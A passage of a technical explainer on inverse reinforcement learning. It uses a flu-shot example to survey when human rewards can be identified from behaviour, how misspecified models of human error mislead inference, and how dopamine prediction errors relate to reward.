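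In immune winters Miriam has the shot 27% of the time, and log(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so c, her dislike of the shot, is about 1. In ordinary winters the difference is 0.15f − c = 2, so f must be about 20.

A different discount factor works too. Suppose Miriam has a twin with the same rewards who gives half as much weight to anything after October. For the twin, the lower risk of flu is worth 1.5 instead of 3, so the shot is better by only 0.5 and the twin gets it 62% of the time. The observer can again solve two equations for the two costs.

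A second environment does not always help. In a harsh winter with risks of 35% without the shot and 20% with it, the difference is still 15 percentage points, so Miriam still has the shot 88% of the time and the observer gets the same equation again. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward stays ambiguous if some change to it counts as shaping in both environments, even if the potential differs between them.

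Environments that differ only slightly are also of little use in practice. If the shot lowered the risk by 14 points in the second winter, Miriam would get the shot 86% of the time. In principle that determines both costs, but an error of one percentage point in this frequency would change the estimated cost of flu by about 8. Cao and colleagues warn that the stability of their result depends on how much the environments differ.

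A single environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied maximum entropy agents that act for a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment. They distinguished weak identifiability, where the observer learns the return of every history up to a constant, from strong identifiability, where the observer learns the reward for every state and action up to a constant.

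If the environment has no randomness and the agent always starts in the same state, weak identifiability always holds. The probability of each history is then proportional to the exponential of its return, so comparing how often two histories occur gives the difference between their returns. Strong identifiability depends on the layout of the environment. If an agent has to move back and forth between two rooms, adding 1 to every reward in one room and subtracting 1 in the other changes the total for every history of the same length by the same amount, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. If the agent can also stay where it is, histories of the same length can contain different numbers of visits to each room, so the same change to the rewards would alter its behaviour.

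Kim and colleagues studied worlds in which the agent can get from every state and action to every other. They proved that, if the agent has enough steps, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. They apply this to a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze of cheese, scents and traps. They advise including a place in the maze where the mouse can stay still.

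Even weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. In one counterexample, every action leads to a random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent's actions can't make that state more likely, so it chooses each action with equal probability, as it would if every state had the same reward.

Cao and colleagues extended the result to worlds where outcomes involve chance, if the observer knows the value of the final states. The agent must be able to reach every state after some common number of steps, and its actions must lead to varied enough patterns of visits. Miriam's case doesn't meet these conditions, because she makes one decision in October and never returns to it.

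### Choosing what to observe

If varied environments reveal more about a person's reward function, an observer who can choose the environment should choose it carefully. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person with the same private reward function across many tasks, each of which adds a known reward. In the paper's example, a self-driving car gets a known reward for parallel parking, while the private reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

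In their method, the person can either stay in each state or move to a reference state worth zero. The observer adds a known reward for staying and watches what the person does. If the person stays, the private and added rewards sum to at least zero, and if the person leaves, they sum to zero or less. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state's private reward, and one demonstration can cover all the states. If the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks are enough to find every one to within 0.001. An observer could do the same with an immune Miriam by offering her different amounts of money to have the shot. The method assumes that the person always takes the better option and that the added reward is in the same units as the private one.

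Amin and colleagues also considered a machine that has no control over its tasks. It proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates a better one only when the proposal is bad enough. The machine may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, for instance, it may not learn enough to do so, but it can repeat the policy it was shown. However the tasks are chosen, the number of bad proposals is limited, and the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown rewards.

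Between these extremes, an observer may have a fixed set of environments to choose from and be able to collect only a few demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. For each environment, the method calculates how strongly the person's policy would respond to small changes in the reward. Raising the penalty for flu by 20 and the penalty for the shot by 3 doesn't change Miriam's choice in an ordinary winter, so observing more ordinary winters provides no information about that combination. Observing an immune winter does, because her choice then depends only on the penalty for the shot.

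The algorithm first goes through every environment on the menu to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the one with the most left to reveal. Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the menu shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the menu. In an environment outside the menu, there may be a further error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from aspects of the reward that no environment on the menu reveals.

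The method was tested on simulated agents in 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. After 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the first phase did as well as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. This version often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An agent in such a maze wanders evenly among the squares it can reach, which shows that those squares are all equally good.

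Another experiment used menus of ten randomly generated environments. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly varied menu | Unevenly varied menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
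| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

The bottom two rows concern the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. A reward function learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a direct copy of the behaviour. IRL did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. The simulated agents followed the assumed model exactly and the environments were small, so the figures probably overstate the performance of all the IRL methods.

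An observer can seldom arrange a person's environment. Nobody can make Miriam immune for an experiment. An observer could compare her with a neighbour who is already immune, but only by assuming that the two have the same rewards.

### Choosing a reward without more evidence

Without varied data, the observer can do as economists do and fix either one action's reward, called an anchor, or the average reward in each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows how to get the average from separate data, such as records of how patients fared under standard care.

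If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, but they will fit the behaviour just as well. According to the same work, the maximum entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The observer can therefore find a reward function that satisfies the anchor and matches the behaviour perfectly, even if the person doesn't follow the model at all.

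In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask what a machine should do in a new environment if it has no further data and no trustworthy anchor. It has only the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the behaviour. Many methods pick one reward function from this set, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A cautious method instead picks the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest, but this can be overly conservative and hard to compute.

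Lazzati and Metelli prefer a policy that does well on average across a bounded part of the feasible set. Expected return is proportional to reward, so the policy with the highest average return is also the best policy for the average reward. The machine therefore only has to find this average reward, called the centroid, and plan with it. They derive a formula for the centroid under three common models of human behaviour, including perfect optimality and maximum causal entropy.

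Averages depend on how the observer weights the possibilities, and a weighting that looks neutral may favour one choice. Suppose an observer considers every cost from 0 to 20 equally likely, both for the shot and for flu. The shot is worthwhile only if its cost is less than 0.15 times that of flu, so before seeing Miriam do anything, this observer has assumed a 92.5% chance that skipping the shot is better. Lazzati and Metelli chose their bounded sets to avoid favouring some policies over others in this way.

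In a simplified version of this idea, the feasible rewards for Miriam satisfy 0.15f − c = 2, where f is the penalty for flu and c is the penalty for the shot. If the observer limits f to between 0 and 20, c lies between −2 and 1. The central reward function then gives −10 for flu and +0.5 for the shot, so a machine using it would book a needless appointment for Miriam even if she were immune. If the upper limit for f were 40, the centre would be reward A. A centroid is a reasonable compromise when a machine has to act, but it gives no new information about what Miriam wants.

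### Advantage mistaken for reward

Instead of watching people act, observers can ask them to compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that people often judge the quality of the decisions in each clip instead.

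Suppose every step of a journey gives a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and another shows two steps directly away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, but most people would prefer the first. The clips differ in regret, which is how much the decisions in a clip reduce the expected return compared with the best decisions available. The first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and two more are needed to undo them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the regret model described people's actual preferences better than partial return did.

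For a single action, regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V are the values under the best policy. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. If people answer according to regret but the algorithm assumes they answer according to partial return, it learns the advantage function and uses it as the reward.

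In Miriam's case, the shot has an advantage of 0 and skipping it has an advantage of −2. Flu has an advantage of 0 because someone who has already caught it has no decision left. These advantages equal reward B with 2 subtracted from both October actions. If they are used as the reward, the shot is the better choice in an ordinary winter, and also when she is immune.

Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact advantage function as the reward keeps the same policies optimal in the original environment. It also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward shows which action is best. In their simulations, a standard learning program needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage than on the true reward. This may explain why the usual model works so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

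An estimated advantage function is less safe to use as a reward than the exact one. Adding the same number to every step doesn't change how well the estimate fits comparisons between clips of equal length, so the best action in a state may have a value above or below 0. This matters when the agent can end the task. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that uses the estimate as its reward will repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even when it would be better to carry on.

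To test this, Knox and colleagues simulated preferences with the regret model in 90 small grid worlds. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips and whether the answers were noisy, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run they compared an agent that planned with the estimate as its reward against one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. The sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them, and in the other two both agents were nearly optimal. Extending some clips past the end of the task, with steps worth nothing, brought the best values closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem completely.

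Chatbot training may involve the same mistake. Developers of ChatGPT and similar systems asked people to compare replies, fitted a function to the answers using the partial return model, and trained the system to produce replies that scored highly. They treated each reply as a complete task, which amounts to setting γ to 0, even though a conversation has many turns. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the function is a reward, because the benefit of a good reply may come only later in the conversation. If the function is an advantage, it already includes the effect of later turns, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The program is the same in both cases, but a developer who reused its scores as rewards in a new setting would make the same error as an observer who used reward B for an immune Miriam.

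## When the person errs or is misinformed

Suppose Miriam knows that her risk of flu is 20% but believes that the vaccine won't reduce it. Her rewards are still −1 for the shot and −20 for flu. She expects a return of −5 with the shot and −4 without it, so she declines.

An observer who assumes Miriam knows the true risks will misread her choice. A well-informed person has the shot whenever the disutility of flu, f, is more than 6⅔ times the disutility of the shot, c, so the observer concludes that Miriam's f is less than about 6.7 times her c. A machine that used any figure below that would also calculate that the shot was not worth having.

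More data can make an observer more confident in the wrong answer, and here they do. If Miriam is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, having the shot seems worse to her than skipping it by 1, so she has it in 27% of winters. If the observer knows that the shot itself has a reward of −1, he solves 0.15f − 1 = −1 and concludes that she doesn't mind flu. A second environment was enough to identify her rewards when her beliefs were accurate, but here it supports the error, because she also has the shot 27% of the time when she is immune, as someone who didn't mind flu would.

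The observer could treat her belief as another unknown. Let d be the reduction in risk that she expects from the shot. Her choice depends on d × f − c, so an observer who knows c can learn only the product of d and f. If she gets the shot in 88% of winters, the product is 3. An expected reduction of 15 percentage points and a disutility of 20 for flu would fit her choices, but so would 30 points and 10, or 5 points and 60.

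### Planners and rewards

People act against their own interests because they hold false beliefs, but also because they forget, procrastinate and misjudge how long things take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent all such failings in the planner, the rule p that turns a reward function R into a policy π.

The assumptions favor the observer. It knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so it can already predict everything the person will do. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

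Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. To prove it, take any reward function and let the planner be a rule that returns the observed policy whatever the rewards are. Five of the pairs compatible with Miriam's refusal are:

| Planner | Reward | Best plan for a machine with that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best option, given the true risks | Shot −1, flu −5 | Skip the shot |
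| Best option, if the vaccine were useless | Shot −1, flu −20 | Book the shot |
| Worst option, if the vaccine were useless | Shot +1, flu +20 | Help her catch flu |
| Always declines, whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Highest immediate reward | Declining +1, all else 0 | Make sure she declines |

All five predict the same refusal, but they give a machine incompatible goals. Varied environments helped to separate rewards A and B, but they may not help here, because a planner can specify what the person does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that any policy a machine adopts without knowing the reward function will, for some reward function, lose at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

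### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Some of these pairs look contrived, and scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the simplest compatible pair is the right one. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

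1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A program for any compatible pair is therefore also, with a short addition, a program for the policy, and it can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as the planner that ignores rewards, or a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

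A realistic pair is probably more complex, because it has to include when and how badly the person errs. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, so we can't determine from a policy alone how much of it to call error. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a realistic pair.

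An observer who somehow excluded the degenerate pairs would face another problem. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign:

−p(R) = p(−R)

If we now reverse the rewards as well, the two changes cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Negating both the planner and the rewards produces the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the description. For the well-informed Miriam, who has the shot, the negated pair describes someone who gets +1 from an injection and +20 from flu, and who always picks the option with the lowest expected return. That return is 2 with the shot and 4 without it, so she has the shot. Simplicity therefore gives no basis for deciding whether she dislikes flu and chooses well or loves flu and chooses as badly as possible.

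The argument depends a little on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right pair has a very short description. It holds for languages that can express operations like negation briefly. The simplicity rule still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length. It also fails if it limits the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair.

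The first theorem is unsurprising, since nothing could be inferred if every planner were allowed. The result about simplicity matters more, because a preference for simple explanations solves many other problems of this kind. Learning what people want is still possible, but both results show that the observer needs an assumption it cannot test by watching their behaviour.

### What could settle the matter

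Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they state what counts as a mistake or which rewards are likely. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

A modest assumption is that people usually get more of what they want than they would by chance. This rules out that Miriam picks the worst option or ignores her rewards. She could still have a reward for declining, which would make her refusal perfectly rational, so the observer also has to assume something about rewards, for example that people care more about illness than about refusing things. Even with both assumptions, Miriam might hardly mind flu, or she might be misinformed.

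Resource rationality offers a more principled assumption. It holds that thinking takes time and effort, and that people make good use of the limited thinking they can do. Suppose Miriam gives the vaccine a 10% chance of working as advertised, and the time and effort of looking up the evidence would lower her utility by 0.5. If the vaccine works, having it is worth 2 more to her than skipping it, so she can expect to gain only 0.2 by checking, and it is reasonable for her not to. If she doesn't check, the observer can infer that flu would lower her utility by at most 40, since checking would otherwise have been worthwhile. Resource rationality also makes the anti-rational planner look implausible, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best and gains her nothing.

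Armstrong and Mindermann see two weaknesses in resource rationality as a source of priors over planners. First, working out which biases are efficient, and in which ancestral environment, seems extremely difficult in practice. Second, the approach assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they think is certainly false. The example avoids the second problem only by taking Miriam's own costs as given, when those costs are what the observer was trying to find.

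The observer could instead ask Miriam why she refuses the vaccine. If she says that it doesn't work, her refusal no longer suggests that she is indifferent to flu. But speech is behaviour too, and a complete policy includes everything she would say, so the first theorem still applies. She might blame the vaccine because she is embarrassed about a fear of needles, so the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say about such things.

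That is still much easier to defend than a guess about which bias someone has, and the observer can partly test it. The observer could show Miriam the results of a vaccine trial. If she then accepts that the shot lowers her risk by 15 points and starts getting it in 88% of winters, the product d × f has risen from 0 to 3, and her disutility from flu must be 20. People's reports on their own values and rationality are less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change what people report about their values.

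An observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Her action is the same, but the two calculations use different information. An observer looking at her brain would have to know which activity represents her estimate of winning to tell them apart.

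### Building known errors into the human model

If an observer knows how people tend to err, it can put those errors into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for inconsistency over time. They modelled the inconsistency as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

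Evans and colleagues simulate agents that walk around a small town looking for lunch. One agent sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. They call this agent naive because it fails to foresee the temptation. A sophisticated agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Their program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, given the observed walks. For example, it weighs the possibility that the agent took the longer route to avoid temptation against the possibility that it wanted noodles and did not know the noodle shop was closed.

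In one example, the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The new model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because an agent that preferred donuts would have had no reason to take the longer route to avoid them.

The researchers then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations, and gave the highest ratings to those involving temptation. In a third, people wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three the model rated highest.

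A 54% majority of 50 people is 27 people, too few to rule out an even split. The experiments also compare the model with human judgement, not with anyone's true preferences. They are evidence that people use assumptions about temptation and ignorance when they judge others, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose, but they can't show that those assumptions are correct.

Assuming the wrong error can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who attributes every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine with that reward function might delete the draft so that the student could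 write it again.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner from data, without being told which errors to expect. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without noise, in 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one underestimated the chance of slipping and one overestimated it. The program modeled the planner with a neural network and had 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator.

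They scored each method by planning with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned, averaged over the twelve demonstrators:

| Assumption about the planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned first from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
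| Learned together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows show how much a normative assumption can improve the inferred rewards. They differ only in whether the planner began as an imitation of an optimal agent. Without that start, the rewards were almost useless, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

The reward functions learned without the special initialization were worthless, even though they gave good predictions when paired with their learned planners. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes and used each learned planner and reward function to predict what the demonstrator would do next. With the optimal demonstrator, the version without the special initialization was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version with it.

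Learning the planner also reduced performance, because the neural network only approximated planning. With the optimal demonstrator, the method that used known rewards reached 86.9%, while an exact planner reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and recommended something between a fully learned planner and a fixed list of known biases. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the approximation may now matter less, but a starting assumption would still be necessary.

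### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's reward is often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes the irrational person makes.

Suppose an observer knows that the shot lowers Miriam's utility by 1 and that flu lowers it by either 10 or 20. A well-informed Miriam who always chooses the better option has the shot in both cases, so the observer can't tell from her choice which value is right. Now suppose she believes that the shot lowers her risk by only 7 percentage points, and the observer knows this. She would expect the shot to prevent an average loss of 0.7 if flu lowered her utility by 10, and 1.4 if it lowered it by 20. She has the shot only in the second case, so the observer can now tell from her choice which value is right.

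Chan and colleagues studied such effects by altering the Bellman equation one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities models an optimist or someone with an illusion of control, changing the discounting models a short-sighted person, and changing the rewards models someone who dreads losses. They used simulations because interpreting real people's answers about their reward functions would require a theory of human error.

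In 20 random environments with ten states each, every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting that led to better inferences than perfect rationality. A driving simulation showed why. Each driver merged into traffic with one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their behaviour gave the observer almost no information about their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when they cared enough about speed.

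In the same simulations, an observer that treated a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes made inferences that were worse than its prior. In those cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. A rough idea of the bias was often enough to avoid this. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did an observer that expected the wrong form of short-sightedness.

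Uncertainty in the situation can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses single yes-or-no decisions by someone who trades off two kinds of mistake. If the shot were always either useless or worth 15 points, Miriam's choices would give only a loose bound on how bad she considers flu compared with the shot. If its benefit varied from winter to winter, an observer could see that she starts having it at 5 points and infer that she considers flu exactly 20 times as bad as the shot. The paper also gives conditions under which this works even for people who do not decide optimally.

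### How small an error can mislead

No human model will ever be exactly right, so it would help to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022) give a general test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the observer assumes that the person follows model H, but the person actually follows rule G. If the person's reward function is R, their behaviour is G(R), and with unlimited data the observer infers some reward function R′ for which H(R′) = G(R). The error is harmless if R′ ranks all policies in the same order as R.

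In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An error is therefore harmless only if it has the same effect on behaviour as one of these changes to the reward function.

A wrong value of β passes the test. If Miriam's true β is 0.5, she has the shot 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 1 infers a difference of 1 instead of 2, which halves every reward but preserves the ranking. But an observer who has already fixed the reward of the shot at −1 cannot halve everything, and will infer a reward of −13⅓ for flu. Miriam's false belief fails the test because it makes her behave like a well-informed person who doesn't mind flu, and that person ranks the two options in the opposite order.

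A pass-fail test of a model doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured how far apart two reward functions are. Ordinary distance is unsuitable because rewards of +0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite actions. Their measure removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then rescales both reward functions to the same size. It ranges from 0, for identical rankings, to 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

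Suppose flu lowers Miriam's utility by only 7, so that the shot is better by 0.05 and she chooses it 51.2% of the time, but she forgets one appointment in twenty. The observer sees her get the shot in 48.7% of winters and infers that it is slightly worse than skipping it. This reversed ranking is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, yet acting on it would lower Miriam's utility by only 0.05 a winter. If flu lowered her utility by 20, the same forgetfulness would reduce the observer's estimate of that loss to 17.6. A large error on this scale is a warning that the inferred reward function can't be trusted, but the harm depends on what is at stake.

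The observer can also be wrong about which options the person has. If the clinic had run out of vaccine, Miriam's failure to get the shot would reveal nothing about her. Skalse and Abate report that Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that some mistakes of this kind are catastrophic for the inference.

Discounting needs particular care because IRL normally assumes a fixed factor γ. Suppose Miriam discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d months away by 1 + d, and that flu typically strikes three months after the shot. In September, the October appointment has a disutility of 1/2 and a benefit of 3/5, so she books it. On the day, the disutility is 1 and the benefit is 3/4, so she cancels. No value of γ fits both decisions, since booking requires 3γ³ > 1 and cancelling requires 3γ³ < 1. An observer who saw only the cancellation and ignored discounting would again conclude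 that the disutility of flu to her is less than 6.7. In 2025, Skalse and Abate extended their analysis to people who discount in such ways and found that behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the policy that is best for them.

### People who are still learning

Miriam might eventually correct her own mistake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone discover what is good for them, such as a viewer who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees only the learner's choices, not the rewards the learner experiences.

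One of their learners has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by assuming that it is whatever the learner did last. When there is only one state, the total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the learner's own. But no method can be sure of recovering the size of the rewards, because a learner that settles on the best option reveals only that it is the best.

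If the learner instead keeps making Boltzmann-distributed errors while their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the long-run frequencies of their choices determine the rewards, given an assumption that fixes the rewards' total. These frequencies may converge slowly by human standards. If Miriam thinks the vaccine useless for five winters and then learns the truth, after fifty winters she will have had the shot about 82% of the time, which implies a difference in value of 1.5 instead of 2.

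These guarantees also depend on Miriam learning at all. If she never has the shot, she gets no evidence that it works, and her losses add up forever. The assumption of no long-run regret excludes her, though a helpful machine would most need to understand people like her.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

Even a well-informed person may look further ahead at some moments than at others. Barnes and colleagues got their best results for Google Maps by assuming careful planning for a fixed ten steps. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps change with the situation. Their method learns one reward function and several policies, each based on rewards summed over a different number of steps, and then learns how to mix the policies in each state.

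They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The scores are the share of moments in new episodes at which a method's top prediction matched what the person did:

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
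| Copying behaviour directly | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The method with varying foresight predicted people's actions clearly better than standard IRL, though direct copying still predicted them best. The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Rewards from the new method and standard IRL correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, only slightly lower than the correlations between two runs of the new method, about 0.80 and 0.87. The experiment is therefore evidence that the new method models planning better, but it can't show that the new rewards are closer to what the participants wanted.

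### Demonstrators who all fall short

An observer may also have many demonstrators, none of whom is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the model of how people err with a limit on how much they lose by erring. For each demonstrator, the observer finds every reward function under which that person's loss is within the limit. The observer then keeps only the reward functions that meet this condition for all the demonstrators.

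Suppose the observer knows that the shot lowers Miriam's reward by 1, and assumes that refusing it leaves her at most 2 worse off than the best choice would. Then 0.15f − 1 is at most 2, so f, the reward she loses if she gets flu, is at most 20, which only just allows the true value. If a neighbour with the same rewards chooses perfectly and has the shot, f must also be at least 6⅔. But if the observer had assumed that refusing leaves Miriam at most 1 worse off, the upper limit would be 13⅓, which excludes the true value.

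The researchers tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew a different shortcut and ignored the others. The researchers scored the truly best policy under the inferred rewards and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum entropy IRL, it stayed at about 0.55 regardless of the number of demonstrators, because that method gave high rewards to the most frequent actions, and most demonstrators ignored any given shortcut.

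They also trained a small language model on demonstrations from five simulated sources, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. With all five sources, the learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a slightly wrong one 75% of the time, while maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%.

The method doesn't require an explanation of why people err, but someone has to supply the limits. When nobody knows them, the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. This works for arithmetic because anyone can check the answer. But setting a limit on how much Miriam loses by declining already assumes something about how much she minds having flu.

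## Reward in human psychology

Testing the psychological claim, that the inferred reward function is the one a person's mind uses, requires evidence about brains and feelings as well as choices.

De Font-Reaulx bases his objection to IRL on what he calls a modern orthodox account of human motivation. On this account, people evaluate an experience as good or bad when they have it, and this basic response plays the part of the reward function. The mind then predicts the long-term effects of an outcome and works out how much reward to expect from them. The result is the outcome's total value, which is what people choose by. This is why he says that IRL recovers preferences and not the reward function behind them. (De Font-Reaulx does not equate the basic response with pleasure or pain, an idea he considers empirically implausible.)

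If Miriam's risks vary enough, an observer can still recover her separate rewards for the shot and for flu. But these numbers describe her psychology only if something in her brain corresponds to them. If the simplest version of the orthodox account is right, the same quantity should shape what she learns to expect, motivate her to act, and make the experience good or bad.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

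The best-known evidence for a reward signal in the brain comes from monkeys. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, interpreted recordings from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and movement. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice would have come. Each of these responses occurred in 55 to 80% of the neurons.

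Neurons that simply registered reward would have kept responding to the juice. Schultz and colleagues explained the pattern with temporal difference learning, an algorithm that corrects its predictions at every step. The size of the correction depends on a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the return the learner had expected, and V(s′) is the return it expects from the next state. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and γ = 1. An unexpected drop gives an error of 1. Once the light predicts the juice, the expected return rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so the error of 1 now occurs at the light. The juice then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and an expected drop that doesn't arrive gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

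The neurons therefore track an error that depends on both reward and value. If Miriam's brain used the same formula for losses, she would expect a loss of 1 from flu after the shot (5% of 20). Catching it would give an error of −20 − (−1) = −19. Without the shot she would expect a loss of 4, and the same illness would give an error of −16. A scientist couldn't work out how bad flu is for Miriam from these errors without also knowing what loss she had expected.

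It is uncertain whether these neurons treat losses this way. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set off the bursts, and very few of the neurons responded to signals of unpleasant events. The recordings are mainly of responses to juice and apple, whereas both of Miriam's rewards are losses.

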